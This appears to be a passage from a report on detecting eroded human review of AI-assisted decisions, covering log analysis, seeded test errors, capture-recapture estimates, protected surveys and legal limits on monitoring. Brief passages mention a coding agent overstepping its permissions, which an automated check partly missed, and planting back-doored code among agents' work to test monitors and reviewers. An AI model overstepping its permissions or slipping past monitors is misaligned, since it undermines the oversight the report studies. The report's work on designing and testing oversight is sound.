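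With these settings, a single series would produce a false alarm about once in 18 years. A department that ran a separate test for each of 200 officers would get about 11 a year, so an alarm about one person should lead to a conversation and not a penalty. Holidays, new recruits and unusual cases make real figures vary more than this formula assumes, so the department should estimate the standard deviation from its own baseline weeks. It should also check by other means that officers were reading the reports during those weeks, because if the safeguard had already eroded, the test would treat the eroded level as normal.

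*The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) followed ten workarounds through 13 years of logs at a large teaching hospital. Some remained stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously, and a workaround could switch between these patterns. An institution would therefore do well to run both tests.

The researchers also found that staff seemed to adopt workarounds individually, as they needed them, rather than by copying a colleague. This complicates the idea, supported by the study of construction workers, that habits spread through a team. If staff at this hospital were responding to a shared obstacle, retraining whoever first used a workaround would have done little to stop the others.

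### Comparing the work with the procedure

Process mining reconstructs the whole sequence of steps in each case from the event log, whereas the measures so far count one thing at a time. An auditor can then compare that sequence with the prescribed one. In a benefits office, for example, the AI might be supposed to produce a draft before the caseworker opens the claimant's file, edits the draft and signs it. If a case goes straight from draft to signature, the caseworker may have skipped the review, or may have read the file the day before.

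Outmazgin and Soffer, in *Business Process Workarounds*, tested how much of this they could find in the logs of five processes from three organisations. They could detect four of the six types of workaround they started with. In one purchasing process, only one employee had the authority to give financial approval, but other people gave 304 of the 3,326 approvals. One of these people gave approvals that were scattered over two years. If that person had been covering for a colleague on holiday, the approvals would have clustered in a few short periods.

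In another purchasing process, staff reopened 660 closed requests, changed the information and closed 485 of them without a new approval. A caseworker could similarly change the answers behind an AI score after the office had used it. Some of those changes would be honest corrections, so an auditor would need to see what changed and whether the change would have altered the decision.

The other two types leave sequences that look correct. Staff may split one large purchase into several small ones to stay below an approval limit, or create an entry for a fictitious person because the system has no place for a real step. An auditor who already suspects either can search for it, but comparing sequences will not reveal them. Scanning a copied barcode similarly leaves a correct record.

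Researchers have tested this approach in more detail in hospitals. In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues started with 51 workarounds they had found through observation and interviews at five Dutch healthcare organisations. They chose eight that seemed feasible to trace in the logs of a sixth organisation, a large hospital, and found signs of all eight.

Nurses at that hospital were supposed to enter patients' vital signs in the system immediately after taking them, and before the doctor's visit at 9 a.m. The researchers searched for measurements recorded as taken before 9 but entered after 9. In one case the gap was about three hours. Nurses attributed the delays to time pressure before the visit and a shortage of portable computers. This measure depends on the accuracy of the measurement time, which nurses type in themselves.

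Another rule let nurses order a single dose of medication without a doctor in an emergency. An order's log entry doesn't show whether there was an emergency, so the researchers compared the share of such orders across wards. This method can identify a ward that uses the emergency route unusually often, but not which of its orders broke the rule. Nurses said they also used this route when a doctor was unavailable or not ready to enter the prescription.

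Some departures were improvements. Staff screened patients for malnutrition before formal admission, which saved the ward nurses time. A hospital that looked only for screenings after admission would wrongly count these patients as missed. Nurses also booked dieticians for patients whose screening scores were too low to require one, such as those with swallowing problems, because the score did not cover every relevant factor.

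Analysts can also search logs for workarounds that nobody has described yet. In *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues listed 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround, such as an unusually short time between two steps. They tried three of the patterns on data from the University Medical Center Utrecht. In one sequence, somebody entered full sets of vital signs for five patients in under three minutes. Nobody could take the measurements that fast, so the person had almost certainly written them down earlier and typed them up together.

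When every case appears to break a rule, the auditor may have misunderstood the rule or the data. At the same hospital, a nurse and a physician should both see each emergency patient, but the researchers found that one person had logged both steps in all 5,460 visits that had both entries. One member of staff may have routinely entered both, or the official procedure may not have been what the researchers had assumed.

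The researchers then applied nine patterns to the hospital's emergency room and one of its nursing wards. The software ranked cases by how unusual they were, and a doctor from each department explained the most unusual ones. Van der Waal and colleagues report in their account of the tool that this revealed 11 types of workaround. For example, some patients appeared to have stayed in the emergency room for more than three days. Staff had sent them home but could not discharge them in the system until somebody completed checks, some of which were irrelevant. Busy staff therefore moved the patients' records to another field and finished the paperwork later.

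Each doctor's interview took only an hour and a half. In the emergency room, all nine patterns led to at least one workaround that the doctor recognised. But the doctors mostly saw averages for the most unusual cases, plus one full case for each pattern, so nobody knows what share of the flagged cases were real workarounds. The earlier Dutch study also did not report how many of the six nurses who answered its survey recognised each workaround. These studies are good evidence that logs can help auditors find workarounds, but they do not show how often flagged cases are false alarms.

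Process mining also requires a clear account of the prescribed process, which many workplaces lack. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) used software to build a model from a log of 1,820 patient stays. The model fitted every stay perfectly, but only because it described what staff did, whether or not they should have done it. If an institution bases its standard on a log like this, the standard will include any workarounds the log contains. A study of a smaller company, *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), found that incomplete official models made workarounds harder to detect, and that people had to interpret the results.

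### Using AI to review the logs

No manager can read thousands of log entries a day, so institutions may want software to choose which ones deserve attention. There is less evidence on how well this works than sales of such tools might suggest. Beerepoot and colleagues describe an earlier machine-learning study in which the researchers simulated workarounds by adding artificial deviations to real datasets. Software that detects these deviations may miss the workarounds staff actually use.

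*Whetting the SWORD* (2024) tested a simpler model on real hospital cases. An expert labelled cases as workarounds or normal work, and the software selected which cases to label next, to learn as much as possible from each label. The model's F1 score levelled off at about 0.75 after only 10 to 15 labelled cases.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real workarounds, with recall, the share of real workarounds that the software flags. A score of 0.75 could mean that both are 75%, that the software finds every workaround but 40% of its flags are wrong, or that every flag is right but the software misses 40% of the workarounds. An institution that might discipline staff should care most about wrong flags, while one looking for a badly designed form could tolerate many of them. The researchers also warn that workarounds differ so much between departments that each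 may need its own labelled cases.

Many tools avoid labels by learning what is usual and flagging the rest. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), a review of software that checks who has opened patients' records, focuses partly on such methods. Their main weakness for detecting erosion is that a successful workaround can become more common than the official procedure. The software would then treat the workaround as normal and might flag the few people who still follow the rule.

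A Dutch master's thesis, *Using process mining to detect workarounds*, looked for staff who open patients' records without a valid reason. It described the legitimate patterns of access one by one and removed them, which left a smaller set of cases to investigate. This reduces false alarms, but it would also miss staff whose snooping resembled a legitimate pattern.

Language models could read the free text that these methods mostly ignore, such as the reasons officers give for searches, but their reliability at this is largely unmeasured. *LLM-based event log analysis techniques* (2025), a survey, found that nobody had yet studied whether language models could judge the overall health of a system from its event logs. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, which blocked most of the planted commands but missed some real cases in which the agent had overstepped.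 That check examines an action before it happens, with the user's request available, whereas a model that reads a log afterwards may have only a few words to judge.

An institution can measure these errors itself by having people re-read a sample. Suppose a language model reads 10,000 justifications and flags 1,200 as meaningless. Staff then check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged entries, both chosen at random. They agree with 150 of the flags and find eight meaningless entries among the unflagged ones. At those rates, the whole log would contain about 900 correct flags, 300 wrong flags and 352 misses. The true total would be about 1,250, close to the 1,200 flagged, even though a quarter of the flags were wrong. Because the sample contained only eight misses, the number in the whole log is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 180 to 680.

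Language models that review logs add some errors. The operators under review write the text that the model reads, so it may accept a fluent but false reason and flag a clumsy but honest one. An update to the model can also change what it flags. If flags fall by a third in the month of an update, the institution should run the old and new versions on the same entries before it concludes that staff have improved.

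## Finding what logs miss, and how staff respond to being watched

Event logs miss workarounds such as copied barcodes and chatbots on personal phones, no matter how good the software analyzing the logs is. To find these workarounds, an institution has to test, question or watch its staff, and each method can change how staff behave.

### False threats at airport security

Airports were running similar tests long before Anthropic planted a dangerous command among permission prompts. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots something suspicious presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was not, staff search the bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically add projections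 to between 1% and 4% of bags.

The projections also keep screeners in practice. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never do. An operator who sees one serious AI error a month has a similar problem.

Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projections also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing.

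But the projections were easier to catch than the items in covert tests. Screeners caught 79% of the covert test items, while their average score on projections rose to about 90% during the study. A seeded test is therefore better for comparing teams or periods than for estimating the share of real errors that staff catch.

Some projections look fake, which may explain part of the gap. Screeners who rated a sample for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found visible flaws in 24% of the images and unrealistic scenarios in 26%.

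An institution that plants all its test cases early in a shift will probably overestimate how well staff do later. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projections after only ten minutes.

### Planting errors in AI output

Test cases should resemble the errors the AI system makes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying near misses to reviewers as well as planting known bad outputs. In the invented benefits office, a draft letter used as a test might leave a child out of the household or use last year's income. If a caseworker signed it, the software would have to block it from being sent so that no claimant received a false decision.

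The size of a planted error affects how often reviewers catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the AI's rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. An office that planted only large errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch smaller ones.

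Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. The same experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. A seeded test should therefore record whether the reviewer stopped the bad output.

Using more test cases, or seeds, makes the result more precise. If staff catch 14 out of 100, the standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 100), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 7% and 21%. With 400 seeds, the standard error would be half as large.

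Comparing individuals takes many more. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

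new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the test from 100 to 200 projections raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. At this airport, a reliability of 0.8 took an average of 214 projections, and 0.9 took 481. Screeners needed more projections as their scores approached 90%, because the differences between them shrank. By the last six months, even a reliability of 0.7 took 189 projections.

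In month 12, the ten caseworkers in the benefits office sign 600 drafts a day. If 1% of the drafts are seeds, the office as a whole sees 100 seeds in about 17 working days, but each caseworker takes about 167 working days to see that many. The office could check its overall catch rate every month, but it could fairly rank its caseworkers only about once a year.

Anthropic's planted-command study tested people who use an AI agent. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, found no published test of the people who review alerts from automated monitors. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, among the work of agents at AI companies. The companies would then count how many flaws got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Clinical laboratories in the United States already have to analyse test samples alongside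 real patients' samples, without being told the test samples' known results.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Staff will eventually learn that the tests exist, so it is simpler to tell them at the start and keep only the timing and content secret.

### Estimating what two audits missed

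Seeds test only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A method that ecologists developed to count animals can estimate how many real cases nobody has found. Suppose two independent audits look for improper approvals in the same month's files. One finds 40, the other 30, and 6 cases appear in both.

The second audit found 6 of the first audit's 40 cases, or 15%. If the 30 cases it found were also 15% of all the improper approvals, the total is 30 ÷ 0.15, or 200. Together the audits found 64 different cases, about a third of that estimated total.

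An overlap of only six makes this estimate very uncertain. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. Here it gives 41 × 31 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 181, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 to 281. The office could conclude that it had probably missed many cases, but it could not tell how many.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions, according to *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*. Both sources must cover the same clearly defined group, and researchers must be able to match cases between them reliably. The sources must be independent, and within each source, every case must have the same chance of appearing.

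Audits of workarounds will often break the last two conditions. Suppose police have made 400 improper searches, 100 with obviously empty reasons and 300 with plausible false ones. Two audits that check only for empty reasons find 40 and 30 of the 100, with 12 in both. The formula estimates a total of 100, which leaves out the 300 searches with plausible reasons. The estimate will be too low whenever the same cases are easy for both audits to find.

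An estimate can be too high if the second auditor skips most of the files the first has already opened. The overlap might then fall from six to two, and the formula would give 600.

A third source can help reveal that two others are not independent. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture*, researchers estimated the number of breast cancer cases from three sets of records. They got 958 cases from team meetings and a screening programme, 814 from team meetings and a pathology register, and 766 from the screening programme and the register. The meeting and screening records overlapped less than independent sources would. When the researchers pooled those two sources and compared them with the register, the estimate fell to about 803.

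*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. It warns that the doctors who code a diagnosis in hospital records often also report it to other registers. Two AI audits would be similarly linked if both started from the same complaint.

### Surveys that protect respondents

Some workarounds leave no file to audit, so the institution has to ask staff about them. Staff may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially in a small office. Two survey methods protect them by making it impossible to tell from a person's answer what that person did.

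In a list experiment, half of the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk this week". The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I signed an AI draft without reading it." Each person reports only how many are true. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of staff have signed a draft unread. Researchers need to choose the harmless statements carefully, because anyone who answers "five" has admitted to signing a draft unread.

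This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Reducing the error to 3 points would take more than 2,200 people in each group, so the method suits a national survey better than a survey of one office.

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, needs fewer people. In one version, each person privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. They must say "yes" if they roll a one, say "no" if they roll a six, and answer truthfully otherwise. If 35% of 400 staff say "yes", about 16.7 points of this come from people forced to say "yes" by the die, and the remaining 18.3 points come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully. The estimated share is 18.3 ÷ 0.667, or 27.5%, with a standard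 error of about 3.6 points. A direct question would have an error of about 2.2 points if everyone answered it honestly.

These methods can reduce false answers. In a 2016 study, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in an abortion referendum and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions substantially underestimated the sensitive vote, and randomised response was among the methods that came closest to the actual figure. But randomised response works only if people follow the instructions, and a careful caseworker may refuse to say "yes" to misconduct just because a die roll requires it.

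### Watching staff at work

An observer can see the copied barcode on the doorjamb and ask why it is there. Shadowing also shows what happened just before a shortcut, such as a frozen screen or a phone call. But people often follow the rules more closely when somebody is watching, as some of the Norwegian nurses admitted. Srigley and colleagues measured this effect in 2014 with electronic hand-gel dispensers at a Canadian hospital. Staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight.

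An institution can use its logs in the same way. If caseworkers spend 11 minutes on each draft while an observer is in the office and 6 minutes in other weeks, the observer is not seeing normal work. Longer visits may help, since performing for a stranger all week is tiring. The observer can also explain at the start that they are looking for faulty steps and will not give managers any names.

### Confidential near-miss reports

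Staff often know about a danger long before an auditor does. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

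The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts read each one, call the sender if they need more detail, and remove the names before adding it to a database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

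Reporting also gives people some protection. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who sent NASA a report within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

A scheme for reporting AI workarounds would have to change these terms, because a caseworker who signs drafts unread does so deliberately and would not qualify for the waiver. An institution that wants to hear about such habits has to protect some deliberate departures from procedure too, at least when staff report them before anyone is harmed. The reports also have to go to a body that staff trust, such as another agency or a university.

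Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how common a problem is. An increase in reports may mean that the work has become more dangerous or that staff trust the scheme more.

### The curtain experiment

Being watched can also lead staff to hide good ideas from managers. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a Chinese factory that was then the world's second-largest producer of mobile phones. Managers could see across production floors the length of football fields. Bernstein arranged for three Chinese-born students to join the lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers at the plant knew who they were. The students recorded about 800 hours of observation in a month.

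Experienced workers taught the students quicker ways to do their tasks, then told them to stop whenever a manager came near. Some supervisors acted as lookouts. One student estimated that a trick with barcode stickers was at least four times as fast as the official method. On a whiteboard beside one line, the hourly output always matched the target exactly, but a student noticed that the person filling it in never checked the real count. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and workers said that explaining an improvement to managers took too much effort and could get them into trouble.

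Bernstein then ran an experiment on 16 production lines, each with a day shift and a night shift. For five months, curtains surrounded two randomly chosen lines, which gave four line-shifts behind curtains and 28 without.

| Group | Good units per hour before | Good units per hour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| No curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

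The difference between the two changes is 24.9 units an hour, or about 11.5% of the earlier output. Bernstein's other estimates, which allow for differences between lines and days, range from about 15 to 21 units. The night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, so feeling part of a study probably did not cause its improvement.

Behind the curtains, workers swapped tasks to clear bottlenecks and tried out ideas before showing them to managers. They moved the whiteboard, which showed smoothed figures, outside the curtains and put the real figures on screens inside.

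Only two physical lines in one factory had curtains, and Bernstein could not take them down to see whether output fell. Managers also still tracked output and defects electronically. A benefits office has no such automatic count of wrong decisions, so if it gave caseworkers the same privacy without independent checks, it could hide careless work along with useful tricks. Where those checks exist, supervisors could probably let teams arrange the work themselves.

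### Gaming the monitor and losing trust

Penalties can spoil a seeded test. In 2013, a security company at an Italian airport began imposing unpaid extra hours or lower pay on guards who detected less than 80% of projected threats in a month. At about the same time, the projections began to include everyday items such as nail files and small bottles. Guards responded by pressing the detection button for nearly every bag. This protected their scores but slowed the queues, and a press no longer showed that a guard had recognised anything.

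The guards argued that the new images distracted them from real dangers, and that pressing every time left them freer to look for knives. They also showed one another each new projection. Some learned to recognise an image without knowing what the object in it was. The company dropped the penalties after guards took the matter to labour inspectors, but guards kept pressing indiscriminately.

Caseworkers could game a test of AI drafts in the same way by sending back every draft. The office therefore has to count both the good drafts they reject and the bad ones they catch.

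Thiel and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Management* that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, participants could force a partner to contribute a minimum amount. Most partners gave less when participants set a minimum, and those who reacted badly saw it as a sign of distrust.

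In a 2023 analysis combining 94 samples of monitored workers, Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and some evidence that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive. These averages cover many kinds of monitoring, including crude measures such as keystroke counts, so they do not rule out benefits from a well-designed check.

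Monitoring can reduce some misconduct. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that introduced software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because dishonest staff left. The evidence on whether monitoring makes people resign is weaker. Surveys link monitoring to plans to leave, but a badly run workplace may both monitor its staff more and give them other reasons to go.

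Managers may not notice these drawbacks. In *Making Transparency Transparent*, a later review of research on observation at work, Bernstein found that managers considered observation almost entirely from the observer's point of view.

### Legal limits on monitoring

In the European Union and Britain, data protection law requires employers to have a lawful reason for monitoring staff, tell them about it and collect no more data than they need. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. It said courts should consider whether the employer gave notice, how intrusive the monitoring was and whether a milder method would have worked.

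Covert monitoring can be lawful. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras at a supermarket's tills because the employer reasonably suspected serious theft and filmed for only ten days. This reasoning would give much stronger support to a short, targeted investigation of an officer suspected of stalking than to permanent secret recording of a whole office.

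The EU AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In Germany, elected works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff, so employers may need to negotiate with them before measuring how long each person spends on a draft.

American employers generally have more freedom to monitor staff. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Public employees have some constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a California city's review of messages on a police officer's work pager. Even where the law permits broad monitoring, an institution usually has little right to search personal phones. Protected surveys are therefore one of the few ways to learn how staff use chatbots on those phones.

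### Punishment and amnesty

"Just culture" policies are meant to encourage reporting without excusing everything. In the version that the safety consultant David Marx popularised in hospitals, managers console staff who make honest mistakes, coach those who have drifted into risky habits, and punish only those who consciously disregard a serious and unjustified risk. Most workarounds in this field would count as risky habits.

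The best evidence suggests that staff report more incidents when they are protected for doing so. In 2001, Denmark began protecting aviation staff who reported incidents, and reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson also found higher recorded error rates in units where nurses thought their managers were open about mistakes, probably because those nurses were more willing to report.

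There is less evidence that just culture makes the work safer. In a 2018 survey of American hospitals, Marc Edwards found that most had adopted it, but those hospitals did no better than the others on the quality measures he examined. Some may have adopted the policy on paper but kept blaming staff.

Critics object that an amnesty could excuse serious misuse. An officer who looked up a former partner might report it as a careless search made in a hurry. Aviation reporting schemes deal with this by excluding crimes and letting the regulator act on evidence from other sources. A police force could do the same. A report would then protect the officer from punishment for a shortcut but would not stop an investigation into stalking.

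Another problem is deciding who counts as reckless. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same thing. This test protects staff from blame for bad working conditions, but it would excuse everybody in an office where everybody signs drafts unread. Managers there should examine the workload and still correct the wrong decisions.

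Amnesty is the better policy for shortcuts that help staff get through their work, because punishing staff would mostly teach them to hide the shortcuts. Private misuse should not get amnesty. Flock's automatic suspensions make sense when a possible victim is at risk, but they would be a poor response to a caseworker who signed a draft too quickly.

### A monitoring plan for the benefits office

The invented benefits office could combine several of these methods, since each misses something that another can find.

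| Method | What the office does | What it should catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Tracks very fast signatures and changes to settings every week | Shorter reviews, checks switched off | Drafts left open but unread, work in other tools |
| Seeds | Plants errors in 1% of drafts | Errors that staff miss, whether or not they read the draft | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
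| Independent re-check | Reviews 100 signed decisions a month | Real errors, including unexpected ones | Small changes in the error rate |
| Observation | Spends a day with each caseworker every three months | Workarounds that leave a correct record, and their causes | Habits that stop when an observer arrives |
| Confidential reports | Sends near misses to an outside recipient | Problems that staff recognise | Habits that staff consider normal |
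| Protected survey | Joins other offices in a yearly survey | The overall use of personal chatbots | Which office or person is responsible |

Seeds would reveal the decline in this office much sooner than a re-check. On the earlier assumptions, caseworkers catch 80% of the errors in month 1 but only 44% by month 12. With 100 seeds in each of those months, chance could not plausibly explain a fall that large. But wrong decisions rise only from 1% to 2.8% of those signed, so a re-check of 100 signed decisions would find about one in month 1 and three in month 12, a difference that could easily be luck. The re-check is still necessary because only it can find a new kind of error.

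The methods are also more informative together. If caseworkers sign faster but still catch the seeds, they may have become more skilled. If they keep drafts open as long as before but miss more seeds, they may be trusting the AI too much or doing something else while the draft is open, and an observer could find out which. If the logs and seed results look normal but a survey finds widespread use of personal chatbots, the office has a problem outside the system it monitors.

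Seeds should count towards caseworkers' targets, since six full checks a day would take the team 72 minutes. Supervisors should see only the results for the whole office, which would give caseworkers less reason to send back every draft. If missed seeds increase soon after the target rises from 45 to 60, the office should lower the target before it retrains anyone.
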